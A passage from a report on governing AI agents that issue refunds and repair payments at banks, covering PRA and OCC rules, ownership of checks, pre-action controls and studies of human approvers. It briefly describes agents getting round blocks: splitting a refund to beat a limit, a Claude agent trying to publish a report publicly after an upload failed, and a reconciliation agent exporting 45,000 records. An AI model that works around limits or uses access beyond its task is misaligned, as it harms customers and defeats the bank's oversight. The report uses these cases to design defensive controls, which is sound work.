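The Risk Control Part of the PRA Rulebook applies to UK banks whether or not they have internal capital models. It requires a risk management function that is independent of the bank's operational functions and has enough authority, resources and access to the board. The head of the function must be an independent senior manager, and the bank may not remove them without prior approval from the board in its supervisory role. At a small bank, another senior person can do the job if this creates no conflict of interest.

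The Compliance and Internal Audit Part requires a permanent, independent compliance function. Compliance staff must have access to all relevant information, and their pay must not compromise their objectivity. They must not take part in the activities they monitor, although smaller and simpler banks can get some relief from this last rule. The Part also requires internal audit to be separate from the bank's other functions and activities, where this is proportionate to the business's size and complexity.

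These requirements contain nothing specific to agents, but they affect both kinds of check. A compliance officer who approved repairs before release would be taking part in the activity and would be badly placed to monitor it afterwards. Because compliance staff are entitled to all relevant information, they can insist on sampling from the payment system's own records instead of a list the payments team has prepared.

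### The senior managers who would answer for a failed check

The Senior Managers Regime, which the PRA and the FCA run together, makes named individuals answerable for particular parts of a bank. Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, so a regulator investigating a failure can look up who was in charge. The table shows who would probably be answerable at the subsidiary.

| What went wrong | Senior manager likely to answer |
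|---|---|
| The payments team approved large repairs without reading them | Executive responsible for the payments business |
| A software change switched off the $50,000 rule | Head of operations and technology (the chief operations function) |
| The second line accepted the payments team's error rate without question | Chief risk officer |
| Nobody validated the agent's language model | Senior manager accountable for model risk, probably the chief risk officer |
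| Compliance never tested refunds against consumer protection rules | Head of compliance |
| Internal audit left the agent out of its plans | Head of internal audit |

More than one person may be accountable for the same failure. During the consultation on SS1/23, banks complained that the senior manager for model risk seemed to be taking on first-line as well as second-line duties. The PRA replied that this responsibility does not replace those of other senior managers. The payments team therefore remains responsible for its agent even when the chief risk officer is accountable for the validation framework.

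The regulator can hold a senior manager liable for an agent's mistake only if it shows that the bank broke a requirement, that the manager was responsible for the activity, and that the manager failed to take the steps a person in that position could reasonably be expected to take. Records of who checked the agent, what they found and what happened next would therefore be important evidence for either side.

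In April 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 for failing to take reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised its outsourcing during a 2018 move to a new computer system. A senior manager who accepted an AI vendor's claims about an agent's accuracy without checking them might face a similar complaint.

In July 2025, the Treasury and the two regulators consulted on making the senior managers regime less burdensome while keeping the principle of personal accountability. The proposals included allowing more time to arrange cover when a senior manager leaves unexpectedly, and the Treasury also proposed cutting the number of roles that need advance approval. In January 2026, Gerken and Wallis (2026) told bank chief executives in *UK Deposit Takers Supervision* that the PRA was pursuing reforms and would review applications for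 these roles faster. The regulators had planned to publish final rules in mid-2026, so a bank should check the current list of roles before assigning responsibility for an agent.

Parliament has pressed for more detail on what that principle means for AI. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticized the regulators' "wait-and-see" approach in January 2026. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year, including on the accountability and assurance the FCA expects. In its *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank of England defended the existing rules as flexible and focused on outcomes, but promised to act when justified.

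The FCA has since published two documents that a bank using agents for refunds should read. *AI in financial services* (October 19, 2026) gives examples of good and poor practice, and *Our approach to Agentic AI* (November 24, 2026) explains what the FCA expects of firms that develop and deploy agents.

### What the PRA told 21 firms about validation and monitoring

On October 20 and 22, 2025, the PRA met the chief risk officers of 21 firms to discuss how SS1/23 applies to AI. Its slides, *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), are discussion material and cover AI models in general, not agents. But they include supervisors' observations of banks, so they are a good guide to the questions supervisors are likely to ask.

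One concern was that banks did not monitor their AI models often enough. Their policies typically tied the frequency to a model's importance but set no numerical limits. The PRA suggested that six months between reviews may be too long for a model that recalibrates itself. The illustrative agent takes about 600,000 actions in six months. It may not recalibrate itself, but it can still change between reviews, because its vendor can update the language model and the bank's engineers can rewrite its instructions.

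The PRA also recommended tracking small changes, because a series of them can add up to a large one. If engineers edit the agent's instructions 20 times and judge each edit too minor to validate, the bank may end up with an agent that no independent reviewer has examined. The bank could set measurable triggers for a new validation, such as a certain number of edits or a rise in the error rate.

The PRA also observed that banks often test models on clean data and then use them in messier conditions, so the test results can be too optimistic. A repair agent that does well on tidy addresses may do badly on the ones customers type. The PRA also warned that popular techniques for explaining which inputs drove a model's output can mislead when the inputs are correlated, as they usually are. This matters more for the fraud model that scores the subsidiary's payments than for the agent, but validators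 may rely on both.

Some AI models could deteriorate so abruptly that a bank has little time to fix them. The PRA advised banks to consider having an approved fallback model ready for this and, in extreme cases, a kill switch. Even frequent sampling could be too slow to contain such a failure.

### Autonomy and the shortage of second-line expertise

The Bank of England held three more roundtables in late 2025, with large and small banks and insurers. According to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), second-line risk teams were still cautious about AI, which could delay its use. Participants disagreed about whether so much caution was desirable. Possible reasons for the caution were a shortage of people with AI skills and the wish to be able to show supervisors that the bank met their expectations.

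The shortage makes SS1/23 harder to follow, because validators should be separate from the developers and expert enough to challenge them. A bank with only a few people who understand agents could move some of them from the deploying team to the second line, but the deploying team would then be worse at preventing errors. If the bank keeps them all in the deploying team, its validators may be independent but unable to tell whether an agent works.

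Several participants said that banks' traditional approach to validation would be unsustainable as banks use more agents. They doubted that validators could keep working out how a model turns inputs into outputs, and wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on what the whole system can do. They also thought that agents made it harder to rely on a human in the loop. These are the views of firms that would benefit from a lighter process, but the technical point is reasonable, because validators who cannot trace how an agent reached a decision have to rely more on evidence about what it did.

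Some officials have expressed similar doubts about human approval. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, May 2026) reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body, had suggested that retaining overall accountability matters more. That view would fit the Senior Managers Regime, in which a manager can be answerable for an agent without approving each payment. But it doesn't specify what the manager should do to stay in control, and human approval may still be one of the reasonable steps for payments that are hard to recover.

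The PRA committed to less in its 2026 letters than these discussions might suggest. In January, Gerken and Wallis told banks to have robust risk management frameworks across business lines, risk management and audit, and to prioritise fixing any shortcomings supervisors had found under SS1/23. This supervisory expectation covers AI risks but sets no separate standards for agents. Gerken and Wallis also told banks not to rely solely on third parties' assurances about resilience, and to do their own testing where possible.

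Breeden and Woods (2026), deputy governors of the Bank of England, wrote to ministers on April 1 that the PRA intended to build on SS1/23 that year. They were also reviewing whether the PRA should keep treating all technologies alike or add guardrails for AI. Three weeks later, the PRA's *LIAF01/26* (2026) amended SS1/23, but only to clarify that SS1/23's expectations are not conditions for permission to use internal capital models.

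The letter to ministers also mentions that the AI Consortium, a group of regulators and industry experts, was discussing agents. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2025) warn that members' views do not indicate future policy.

### How the PRA and the OCC compare

Both regulators use reporting lines to protect independence, but the OCC relies on them more heavily. The PRA also relies on named individuals and, for models at the banks that SS1/23 covers, on detailed expectations about the quality of challenge.

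| Basis of independence | OCC | PRA |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Appendix D bars front line executives from overseeing risk management or audit | The Rulebook requires independent risk, compliance and audit functions, and SS1/23 adds separate lines for validators |
| Person | The board controls the appointment, removal and pay of the chief risk and audit executives | Named senior managers answer personally for their areas |
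| Quality of challenge | The 2026 model risk guidance covers it but excludes agents | SS1/23 covers it and probably applies to the language model in an agent |

The PRA expects banks to correct shortcomings under SS1/23 and discusses progress with the senior managers responsible. The OCC, by contrast, has told examiners not to criticize a bank merely for departing from the agency's model risk guidance.

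A group under both regulators cannot cite the US exclusion of agents to skip validation in the UK. A separate UK validation team also would not make up for a US testing team that reports to the chief technology officer. The illustrative group could use one team for both countries if that team worked under a chief risk executive, had no part in building or running the agent, and had enough expertise to challenge the people who did.

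The team would still have to report the UK results separately. Suppose the agent repairs 10,000 payments a month for the group, including 1,000 for the UK subsidiary, and gets 40 wrong. The group's error rate is 0.4%. But if 30 of the errors are in the UK, the subsidiary's rate is 3%, and the senior managers responsible for it could not tell that from the group's figure.

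## Deciding which line owns each check

To decide which line of defense a check belongs to, a bank has to look beyond the department's name at what the check does, whom its owner works for, and what else the owner's unit does.

### A procedure for placing a check

The bank should first describe the check in a sentence that includes who runs it, what they look at and what they can do about a problem. For example, "A reviewer who reports to the head of the call center reads 200 of yesterday's refunds and reverses the wrong ones" is specific enough to assign to a line, but "quality review of refunds" is too vague. The bank can then ask three questions.

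1. Does the check decide whether a piece of business goes ahead? If so, it is part of running the business, and the first line should normally own it.
2. Does the check's owner answer to someone who gains from higher volume or lower costs? If so, the check belongs to the first line even if it never stops a transaction, and the bank cannot count it as independent.
3. Will the owner's unit later test the check? If so, the bank has to move either the check or the testing to another unit.

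If all three answers are no, the second line can own the check, unless the check examines the second line's own work. Such a check should go to internal audit.

The call-center reviewer samples refunds after customers have received the money, so the sample doesn't decide whether refunds go ahead. But it belongs to the first line because the reviewer answers to an executive who gains if the agent handles complaints cheaply. If compliance testers under a chief risk executive read the same 200 refunds, the answer to all three questions is no, and their sample belongs to the second line.

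No regulator prescribes these questions, though each has some support in the rules. The question about volume and savings has the most support, because Appendix D uses a similar test to define front line units and bars their executives from overseeing risk management. The question about testing extends a UK rule that compliance staff must not take part in the activities they monitor.

The question about whether business goes ahead relies more on inference. When the OCC (2014) adopted appendix D, it explained that a unit can be front line without having created the risk. For example, a department becomes a front line unit when it takes over responsibility for another department's loans. A department that takes over responsibility for releasing payments is in much the same position.

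The bank should ask the questions about each check separately, because one department can do both kinds of work. In the OCC's example, a finance department is a front line unit when it runs a bank-wide drive to cut costs, but not when it reports on whether business lines follow the policies for preparing financial statements.

### Why a unit cannot test its own approvals

Suppose the bank is worried about its agent and has compliance approve all 500 large payment repairs each month. At the end of the quarter, compliance tests a sample of 60 of the 1,500 approved repairs. The approvers have misread one of the bank's rules and released 45 payments they should have stopped, so the sample will contain about two of these on average.

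A tester from the same department may well miss both, having learned the rule from the same manual. A tester who does notice has to tell the executive responsible for both the approvals and the tests that compliance sent money to the wrong country. Using a different person for the test guards against carelessness, but it doesn't solve this self-review problem, because the training and the boss are still shared.

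The arrangement also weakens the payments team's sense of responsibility, since the team can now say that compliance approved everything. The OCC observed that banks whose business leaders felt accountable for their own risks fared better in the 2008 crisis than banks that shared accountability among several units. The OCC therefore lets another unit help a front line unit with its duties, as long as the helping unit is not independent risk management.

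Some approvals belong in the second line. The OCC expects independent risk management to review and approve each front line unit's policies and risk limits, so second-line testers will often be testing against limits that their own function approved. This compromises their independence less than approving payments would. Risk managers who approved a $100 limit on refunds can still test whether the system enforces it by submitting a $140 test refund and seeing whether it goes through. They are badly placed to judge whether $100 was a sensible limit, so internal audit should do that.

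### The checks at the illustrative bank

The table applies the procedure to the agent that issues refunds and repairs payments. Reconciliation here means comparing the agent's log with the ledger to find actions that appear in only one of them.

| Check | Who sets the standard | Who runs it | Who tests it | Who gives assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coded limits, such as $100 on refunds | Deploying team proposes, second line approves | Engineers, in the payment system | Second-line testers | Internal audit |
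| Rule checks, such as a search for duplicate payments | Deploying team, within second-line policy | Engineers and payment operations | Second-line testers | Internal audit |
| Human approval of repairs of $50,000 or more | Payment operations, within second-line policy | Payment operations staff | Second-line testers | Internal audit |
| Reconciliation | Finance | Operations staff outside the deploying team | Second-line testers | Internal audit |
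| Deploying team's quality sample | Deploying team, above a second-line minimum | Quality reviewers in the business | Second-line testers, who redo part of it | Internal audit |
| Validation before launch | Second line | Validators who did not build the agent | Internal audit | Internal audit |
| Approval of changes | Second line defines which changes are material | Deploying team approves, and validators review material changes first | Second-line testers who took no part | Internal audit |
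| Independent testing | Second line | Second-line testers | Internal audit | Internal audit |
| Audit | Chief audit executive, under a charter the audit committee approves | Internal audit | Audit's own quality assurance program | An outside reviewer |

Several of these assignments follow from appendix D, including the second line's approval of limits, internal audit's evaluation of the other two lines, and audit's quality assurance program. The OCC adds that internal audit should not oversee an outside party that reviews the whole risk governance framework, including audit's own role. Such oversight would raise the self-review problem again. For UK banks covered by SS1/23, supervisors also expect validators to be separate from developers, at least for the language model.

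The other assignments are matters of judgment. The OCC allows the second line, internal audit or both to test transactions independently for compliance with consumer protection law. The table assigns this testing to the second line because that line can test an agent every month, more often than auditors visit, and because auditors would otherwise have no second-line results to evaluate.

Banks are most likely to leave the row for changes blank. Serine suggests that the business should settle in advance who decides whether a process is still acceptable after a vendor updates its model, while the second line defines what counts as a material change. Otherwise, engineers could rewrite the agent's instructions and decide for themselves that the edit was routine maintenance.

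A bank can fill in such a table only for agents it knows about. In Deloitte's *Banking on trust* (2026), a survey of 135 senior leaders at large banks, 72% of banks had fewer than half of their AI uses in a central register.

### When second-line staff make business decisions

Banks screen payments against lists of people, companies and countries that sanctions forbid them to deal with. When the screening system finds a possible match, it holds the payment, and in many banks a compliance analyst decides whether to release it. Payment repairs are especially relevant because changing a country code can create or remove a match.

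The analyst decides whether business goes ahead, so under the procedure, the check would belong to the first line. But there is a good argument for an exception, because the analyst has the expertise and gains nothing from releasing the payment, whereas the payments team has customers waiting. It seems better to leave the decision with compliance, treat the release desk as the operator of a control, and have a different unit test the releases, such as internal audit or a second-line testing team with a separate manager.

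For UK banks, the Rulebook supports separating the people who release payments from those who monitor the releases. For US banks, the answer has to be inferred from appendix D. The OCC said a chief risk executive should not oversee any front line unit. An examiner who saw the release desk as operational support for payments could therefore object to its reporting to that executive. The bank could reply that the desk exists to stop unlawful payments, not to deliver payments.

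The OCC has given more direct guidance on lending. Many banks require a risk officer to approve loans above a certain size, and have a separate loan review team check loan quality after the bank has made the loans. According to the OCC, loan review may belong to the second or third line, but it should not report to the executive who sets front-line credit policy and oversees individual lending decisions. If a chief risk executive has that job, the bank can appoint a second one to oversee loan review, which appendix D allows, or move loan review to internal audit.

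By analogy, if risk officers approved the 500 large repairs, the second-line testers would have to report to someone else. It would be simpler to leave those approvals with payment operations and have risk officers approve only the $50,000 threshold. The bank would lose an approver with no stake in payment volume, but it would keep its testers independent and the payments team accountable.

Compliance staff can also become too closely involved when they write the agent's instructions. Writing the standard for when the bank owes a refund is ordinary second-line work, but engineers may then ask them to write the agent's instructions too, since they know the standard best. If the wording is ambiguous and the agent refuses valid claims, compliance would be testing the effects of its own drafting.

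The OCC expects risk managers to engage actively with front line units. They may help develop policies and limits from the start, provided they apply their own judgment. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The "four lines of defence model" for financial institutions*, warn that such engagement can gradually lead control staff to adopt the views of the people they control.

A reasonable compromise is for compliance to write the standard, the deploying team to draft instructions from it, and compliance to comment on the draft. Someone who did not comment should do the testing. The OCC's guidelines support the consultation, but this exact division of work is this report's inference.

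### When first-line teams look independent

Moving the call center's quality reviewers to a separate department under the chief operating officer would separate them somewhat from the people whose work they grade. But it would not make them second line, because they would still help a front line unit with its own duties and report to a front line executive. Second-line testers can still reasonably use the reviewers' results after redoing part of the sample, because the reviewers see problems within a day and know the refund process well.

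A central AI platform team is harder to classify. It builds agents for several departments, maintains the software the agents share, and often monitors all of the agents. It issues no refunds and has no customers, but like the engineers who build the refund agent, it is a front line unit under appendix D if it is accountable for any of the risk. It also has an interest in the outcome, because its budget and reputation usually grow with the number of agents that departments adopt.

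In the consultation on the heightened standards, bank associations asked the OCC to change this definition so that banks could count only revenue-generating units as front line, according to FindKnowDo's *Trade Groups Call for Rescission of OCC Heightened Risk Governance Standards*. Platform teams would then fall outside the front line, and payment operations probably would too, although it runs the riskiest part of the illustrative agent's work. The associations have a point about organization-wide functions that create little risk themselves, but platform teams don't fit that description, because a single update from one can change the behavior of every agent in the bank.

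The platform team should still do much of the monitoring, because it can see when one fault affects several departments. The second line should approve the alert thresholds and have its own access to the underlying records.

A bank may also want one executive to lead on AI. Deloitte found that banks with stronger AI governance were more likely to have a visible leader, such as a chief AI officer. Banks with weaker governance more often left the job to someone with a broader first-line role or relied on the chief risk officer to drive it. This finding is a correlation, and Deloitte sells advice on AI governance. Even if such a leader helps, the person who runs the platform should not also approve the standards for testing it.

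### When the bank depends on a vendor or has too few people

Some vendors sell an agent together with a product that monitors it. The OCC lets each of the three lines use outside experts but forbids them to delegate their responsibilities to an outside party. Somebody at the bank must therefore own any check that uses the vendor's monitor.

The rest of the answer is inference. A vendor that charges for each action earns more when the agent takes more actions, and a clean record helps it renew the contract. The monitor may also use the same language model as the agent, in which case one update could change both. The deploying team can use the monitor as a first-line control, but the second line should compare the agent's actions with the bank's own payment records. It should also find out what the monitor misses, for example by running known errors through a test copy of the system.

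The second line has a similar problem when it uses its own agents. IBM Promontory's *Governing Agentic AI in Financial Institutions* describes a structural tension when risk managers rely on agents they also have to challenge and govern. If compliance used an agent to review refunds, compliance would be the deploying team for that agent, and internal audit or another independent reviewer would have to test the agent.

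Small banks have difficulty finding enough people to staff three separate lines. Suppose a community bank has one compliance officer, no audit department, and an agent that takes 2,000 actions a month. Appendix D does not apply to it, and the OCC has said it does not intend to extend the guidelines to community banks. The OCC's general safety and soundness standards and the PRA Rulebook both allow small banks a simpler structure, but neither specifies who should do what.

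Protecting the compliance officer's ability to test matters most, so a branch or operations manager should approve the large payments. A manager from an unrelated department could redo some of the deploying team's reviews. The bank could also hire an outside accountant who reports to the board. Reviewing 100 actions a quarter would take the accountant ten hours, at six minutes an action. If the bank cannot afford even that, it should give the agent less to do, for example by letting it draft payment repairs but not submit them.

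### Criticism of the three lines model

Banks that followed the three lines of defense model have had serious failures, and many critics partly blame the model. A UK parliamentary inquiry into banking standards concluded in 2013 that the model appeared to have promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security", as quoted in Rhizome's *Who’s on first, what’s on second, who’s covering third?* (2019).

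Adding checkers can let more errors through if each one relies on the others. Suppose three people check a payment independently. If each catches 90% of errors, only one error in 1,000 gets past all three. If each relaxes because the other two are there and catches only 45%, about 166 in 1,000 get through. A single checker who catches 90% would miss 100 in 1,000.

The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), an industry body, reviewed the three lines model in 2023. Its *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023) acknowledges that problems kept occurring despite firms' efforts, so people periodically saw the model as badly designed, badly implemented or both. The law firm Burges Salmon's *FMSB publishes spotlight review on the three lines model* says the review credits the model with focusing attention on risk management, but also links it to siloed knowledge, disputes over accountability and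 excessive duplication.

Arndorfer and Minto's paper, which the Financial Stability Institute published, is more specific about what goes wrong. They identify four weaknesses:

- First-line staff have to control risks while their pay depends mainly on revenue.
- Second-line functions often lack real independence from the business.
- Second-line staff may lack the skills to challenge the first line, which tends to pay better and employ more senior people.
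- Internal auditors may misjudge which risks are greatest and so audit the wrong things.

The trader Jérôme Kerviel held unauthorized positions at Société Générale for more than a year. Arndorfer and Minto report that the back office and risk control departments inquired about irregularities multiple times but accepted Kerviel's untruthful answers. Formal separation did not help because nobody challenged the answers forcefully enough. At UBS, internal auditors found control weaknesses at a critical desk trading US mortgage derivatives but took months to finalize their report, and an agent could take several hundred thousand actions in that time.

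Arndorfer and Minto propose making external auditors and bank supervisors a fourth line of defense, with more exchange of information between them and internal audit. Outsiders might have pressed Société Générale harder, but they would help less with the illustrative bank's refunds. Wrong refunds of under $100 each would cost the bank too little to affect an external auditor's opinion on its accounts, or to concern US examiners looking for material financial risks. A fourth set of checkers could also give the other three another reason to relax. Arndorfer and Minto warn that poor information flows among internal audit, external auditors and supervisors could create new problems.

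The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest US banks, makes a different complaint. In its *Comment Letter on OCC Heightened Standards Proposal* (2026), it argues that the OCC's guidelines put documentation and process ahead of identifying risks. It wants the OCC to rescind them entirely and let banks decide how to organize their independent functions within the three lines. Its members would save money if the OCC agreed, but the OCC (2025) has itself called the guidelines extremely prescriptive.

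Others defend the guidelines. According to Banking Dive, one group told the OCC that the existing requirements are "an appropriate floor" for managing risk. Banking Dive also reports that the three lines have become standard even at banks outside the guidelines. The guidelines do not cover community banks, but their trade association, ICBA, said in its *Letter to the OCC Regarding Its Proposal to Modify the Threshold* (2026) that raising the threshold to $700 billion went far beyond what was safe.

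The complaint about duplication is fair when several teams check the same refund for the same thing, but weaker when each team has a different purpose. For example, quality reviewers might read 200 refunds to estimate how often the agent is wrong, and compliance might reread 50 of them to estimate how often the reviewers are wrong. The second reading takes about five hours and provides information the first could not.

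Complaints that the model blurs responsibility are partly an argument for applying it more strictly. The OCC's version makes the front line unit accountable for its risks whatever the other lines do, and a bank can name an owner for every check. But naming an owner doesn't ensure that anyone examines a payment carefully. The failures at Société Générale and UBS don't show whether the model does more good than harm, because losses prevented by second-line tests rarely become public.

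Recent writers on agents mostly want to keep the three lines model and change how banks apply it. Serine argues that the model comes under strain when AI starts to act inside a business process, but still works if each line operates within that process and not only in committees. IBM Promontory also sees no need for a new system of governance, but finds that most supervisory frameworks are designed for AI models that stay the same between reviews, while agents adapt continuously. Both sources have services to sell, but IBM Promontory's point about adaptation is a serious one for a governance model that relies on periodic testing. In Deloitte's survey, only 44% of banks monitored the risks of agents from development to use.

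## Checks that run before the agent's action takes effect

Once a bank knows who owns each check, it has to put the checks in order. Inexpensive automated checks should come first, so that people review only the actions that need judgment. At the illustrative bank, a repair such as the $62,000 payment to York would go through five steps. The payment system verifies the agent's credential and permissions, applies limits on value and volume, and compares the correction with the source records. It then holds the payment if a person has to approve it, and finally releases it.

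These checks have to run outside the agent, because a language model may misinterpret or fail to follow an instruction such as "never refund $100 or more". A payment system set to reject refunds of that size will do so whatever the agent's instructions are.

### Credentials and permissions

The agent needs its own login, because if it used an employee's, the bank would have no reliable record of which of them had prepared a payment. Separate logins also help for refunds and repairs, which need different permissions. For refunds, the agent has to credit customers' accounts. For repairs, it has to read a queued payment and propose corrections, but it doesn't need to create payments, change their amounts or release them.

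*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes a financial services firm that gave its reconciliation agent overly broad permissions. The agent exported 45,000 customer records in response to a request phrased as routine administration. Nobody had to approve the export, and the firm's log recorded it only after the data had left. Payment limits would not have helped, because no money moved. The illustrative bank could guard against this by letting its agent open only the customer record attached to the payment it is repairing.

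First-line engineers set the agent's permissions and test them. IBM Promontory's *Beyond the Black Box* recommends that they also test how the agent behaves when a system denies it access, and that the second line verify that each agent can reach only the tools it needs. Second-line testers can do this before launch by logging in to a copy of the payment system as the agent and trying to release a payment or open an unrelated account. Morrison Foerster reports that, under the OCC's framework for examiners, a bank may document what an agent is permitted to do, who may invoke it, and which data and systems it may access. Testers could use that document as a list of boundaries to test.

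### Limits on value and volume

Because the agent can repeat a mistake, the bank needs limits on total refunds as well as the $100 limit on each one. The agent issues about 3,000 refunds a day. If they average $35, the daily total is about $105,000, so a daily cap of $150,000 would leave room for busy days and still limit the loss from a repeated error.

The payment system should also cap the total refunds to any one customer, because an agent that cannot issue a $140 refund might issue two of $70. It might do this without intending to evade the limit, since agents often look for another way to finish a task when something blocks them. The AI company Anthropic gives an example from its own offices in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). When an upload to an internal drive failed, its Claude agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, and an automated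 check stopped it.

Before the first-line engineers put the limits into use, the second line tests the figures it has approved. For example, it submits two $70 refunds for the same test customer, then enough small refunds to exceed the daily cap.

### Comparison with source records

Next, software compares the agent's draft with records that the agent did not write. For the York payment, it can check that the amount, currency and payee match the customer's instruction, and that the bank has not already sent the same payment. It can also compare the payment's country code with the supplier's international account number, which in many countries begins with a country code. If the number starts with GB, South Africa is probably wrong. For a refund, the software can confirm that the bank charged a $35 fee and has not already returned it.

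The comparison should use the payment message waiting for release, not the agent's description of it. In a small preliminary study for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), the most common agent error was a mismatch between the action the agent described and the one it carried out. Checking only the description would miss such errors.

Exact comparisons cannot settle every case. Whether the bank owes a refund may depend on what the customer wrote in a complaint, and a bank might use a second language model to check the agent's reading of it. If both run on the same model, they may misread it in the same way. An experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), in which the reviewers appear to have been language models, suggests that what the checker looks up also matters. Reviewers who were told that a drafter made errors 3% of the time, when the true rate was 30%, looked nothing up in 29 of 40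 reviews and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of cases. Reviewers who were told the true rate looked something up in every review and let no wrong figures through.

The bank should therefore have a model-based checker retrieve the original records, and should not tell it how reliable the agent is. Withholding the agent's explanation may also be wise. *Counting the Bandages* cites code-review research by Alexopoulos and colleagues, who found that removing misleading descriptions restored a model's ability to detect problems, but warning the model about those descriptions did not.

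First-line engineers and payment operations staff run these comparisons. Before launch, the second line can test the comparisons on records with known mismatches, including some that an earlier version of the agent produced.

### Choosing which actions need approval

A person should approve an action when a mistake would be large, hard to reverse or harmful to a customer, or when the agent has handled few cases of that kind. According to Morrison Foerster, the OCC's framework also mentions operating volume as a factor in how closely people should be involved. Volume matters because each additional class of action that requires approval leaves approvers less time for the others. The table shows a possible selection of actions for the illustrative bank, assuming six minutes per approval. All the figures are invented.

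| Action held for approval | Main reason | Actions a month | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs of $50,000 or more | Size | 500 | 50 |
| Smaller repairs that change the payee | Hard to reverse, and a possible sign of fraud | 100 | 10 |
| Smaller repairs to wages or house purchases | Harm to a customer | 50 | 5 |
| Smaller repairs of an unfamiliar kind | Novelty | 100 | 10 |
| Total | | 750 | 75 |

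The checks would take one employee about half a working month. The 500 large repairs account for most of that time, but the changes of payee may deserve more care. Correcting a country code should not alter who receives the money. If a repair changes the payee, the agent may have made a mistake, or a criminal may have planted a false account number in a document the agent read. A $9,000 payment to the wrong person can be harder to recover than a $62,000 payment that the supplier's bank rejects because of a bad address. The approver should therefore call the customer on a number the bank already holds.

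Waiting for approval can harm a customer whose payment is urgent, so wages and house purchases should go to the front of the queue. The bank also has to count changes to the agent as novelty. After the vendor updates the agent's language model, the bank could have people approve the next 200 repairs, which would take 20 hours.

IBM Promontory recommends that the second line define when human oversight is required, and lists uncertainty as one criterion. A bank should be careful about using the agent's stated confidence to measure uncertainty, because an agent that misreads "York" may still report high confidence. Facts in the payment record, such as a country the agent has never handled, are safer triggers. Payment operations supplies the approvers, and second-line testers check before launch that the payment system holds every class of payment on the list.

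### Release

Approval protects the bank only if the payment it releases is the one the approver saw. When someone approves a payment, the system can store a digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the payment's contents. It computes the code again just before release. If even one digit of the account number has changed, the codes differ and the payment goes back for approval. If nobody responds to the approval request before the daily cut-off, the payment should stay on hold.

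Payment operations runs the release step, and its staff should be able to suspend the agent's login without stopping other payments. The second line can test the release step in a copy of the system by altering one payment after approval, letting another miss the cut-off, and confirming that neither goes out.

### How $81 trillion passed two employees at Citigroup

In April 2024, Citigroup credited a client's account with $81 trillion instead of $280 (Gandel and Franklin, 2025, *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’*, Financial Times). No AI agent was involved, but the error arose in a payment repair under the maker-checker rule.

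In mid-March, Citigroup's sanctions screening stopped four transactions, totaling $280, that were bound for a customer's escrow account in Brazil. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system, so its technology team told a payments employee to enter them by hand on a rarely used back-up screen. The amount field was prefilled with 15 zeros, which the employee failed to delete. A second official, assigned to check the transaction, also missed the error, and the bank processed the entry at the start of the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the error 90 minutes after posting. Citigroup reversed the entry several hours later.

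No money left the bank, and Citigroup told Fortune that its preventive controls would have stopped a payment of that size (Lake, 2025, *Citigroup's $81 trillion mistake is a warning*). The bank may therefore have had an effective check on outgoing payments, but that check did not stop the entry in its own ledger. A simple limit on amounts entered in the back-up screen would have stopped it, since the amount was more than 500 times Citigroup's stock market value of about $150 billion.

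Like the back-up screen, any alternative route that engineers let a repair agent use when the normal one fails needs the same limits and comparisons, because the bank's most unusual payments will otherwise go through its least protected system.

The case also shows why the criteria for approval should include reversibility. Citigroup could undo the $81 trillion entry within hours because both accounts were on its own ledger. But in 2020, it mistakenly sent lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon $900 million instead of a $7.8 million interest payment, and Lake reports that a two-year legal battle followed.

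### How often people catch errors when they approve

One major failure doesn't show how often approvers miss errors. Anthropic ran the largest recent experiment on approving an agent's actions, using its coding agent, which asks the user for permission before it runs a command. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. Partway through each session, it changed the text of one permission request to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what.

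The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), and an automated check blocked 937 (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more requests, while the automated check performed the same throughout.

People blocked only 6 of the 116 commands that the automated check missed, so using both would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. A bank cannot assume that its approvers will catch what the software lets through, because those commands may also be hard for people to spot.

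Anthropic had a commercial reason to publish this result because it was making the automated check its default. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a bank employee who approves a $62,000 payment. They also answered requests in the middle of other work, whereas a payment approver's main task is to compare records. The 13.6% is therefore a poor forecast for a bank, but the decline over a session is a useful warning. Spread evenly over the month, the illustrative bank's 750 approvals would come to about 36 a working day, which the bank could split between two people or into short sessions.

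People also seem to pay more attention when deciding on a whole task than on one of many small steps. Anthropic reports that, in ordinary use, people approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, though many of those rejections may reflect preferences rather than errors. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues studied a task closer to payment approval in *Bias in the Loop* (2025). They asked 2,784 people in the United States to check suggested emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers prepared the suggestions themselves but presented them as an AI system's work. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were skeptical of AI caught more errors than those who favored it.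 Bonus pay for good performance had no consistent effect.

Rejecting a payment repair should take a bank's approvers no more effort than approving it. If approvers have to fix every payment they reject, they have a reason to let doubtful ones through. The bank could have a different employee fix the rejected payments.

The layout of the approval screen may matter as well. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking an agent's work, with 12 participants in each. In one study, participants recognized 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements. In another, a participant believed a log that recorded three items added to a shopping cart when the agent had added only two. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's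 process looked reasonable.

The checklist result is only suggestive because the tasks differed between the two layouts. A later design based on the checklist helped people find errors faster but did not make them meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer. A bank should therefore not assume that a clearer screen will make reviewers more accurate.

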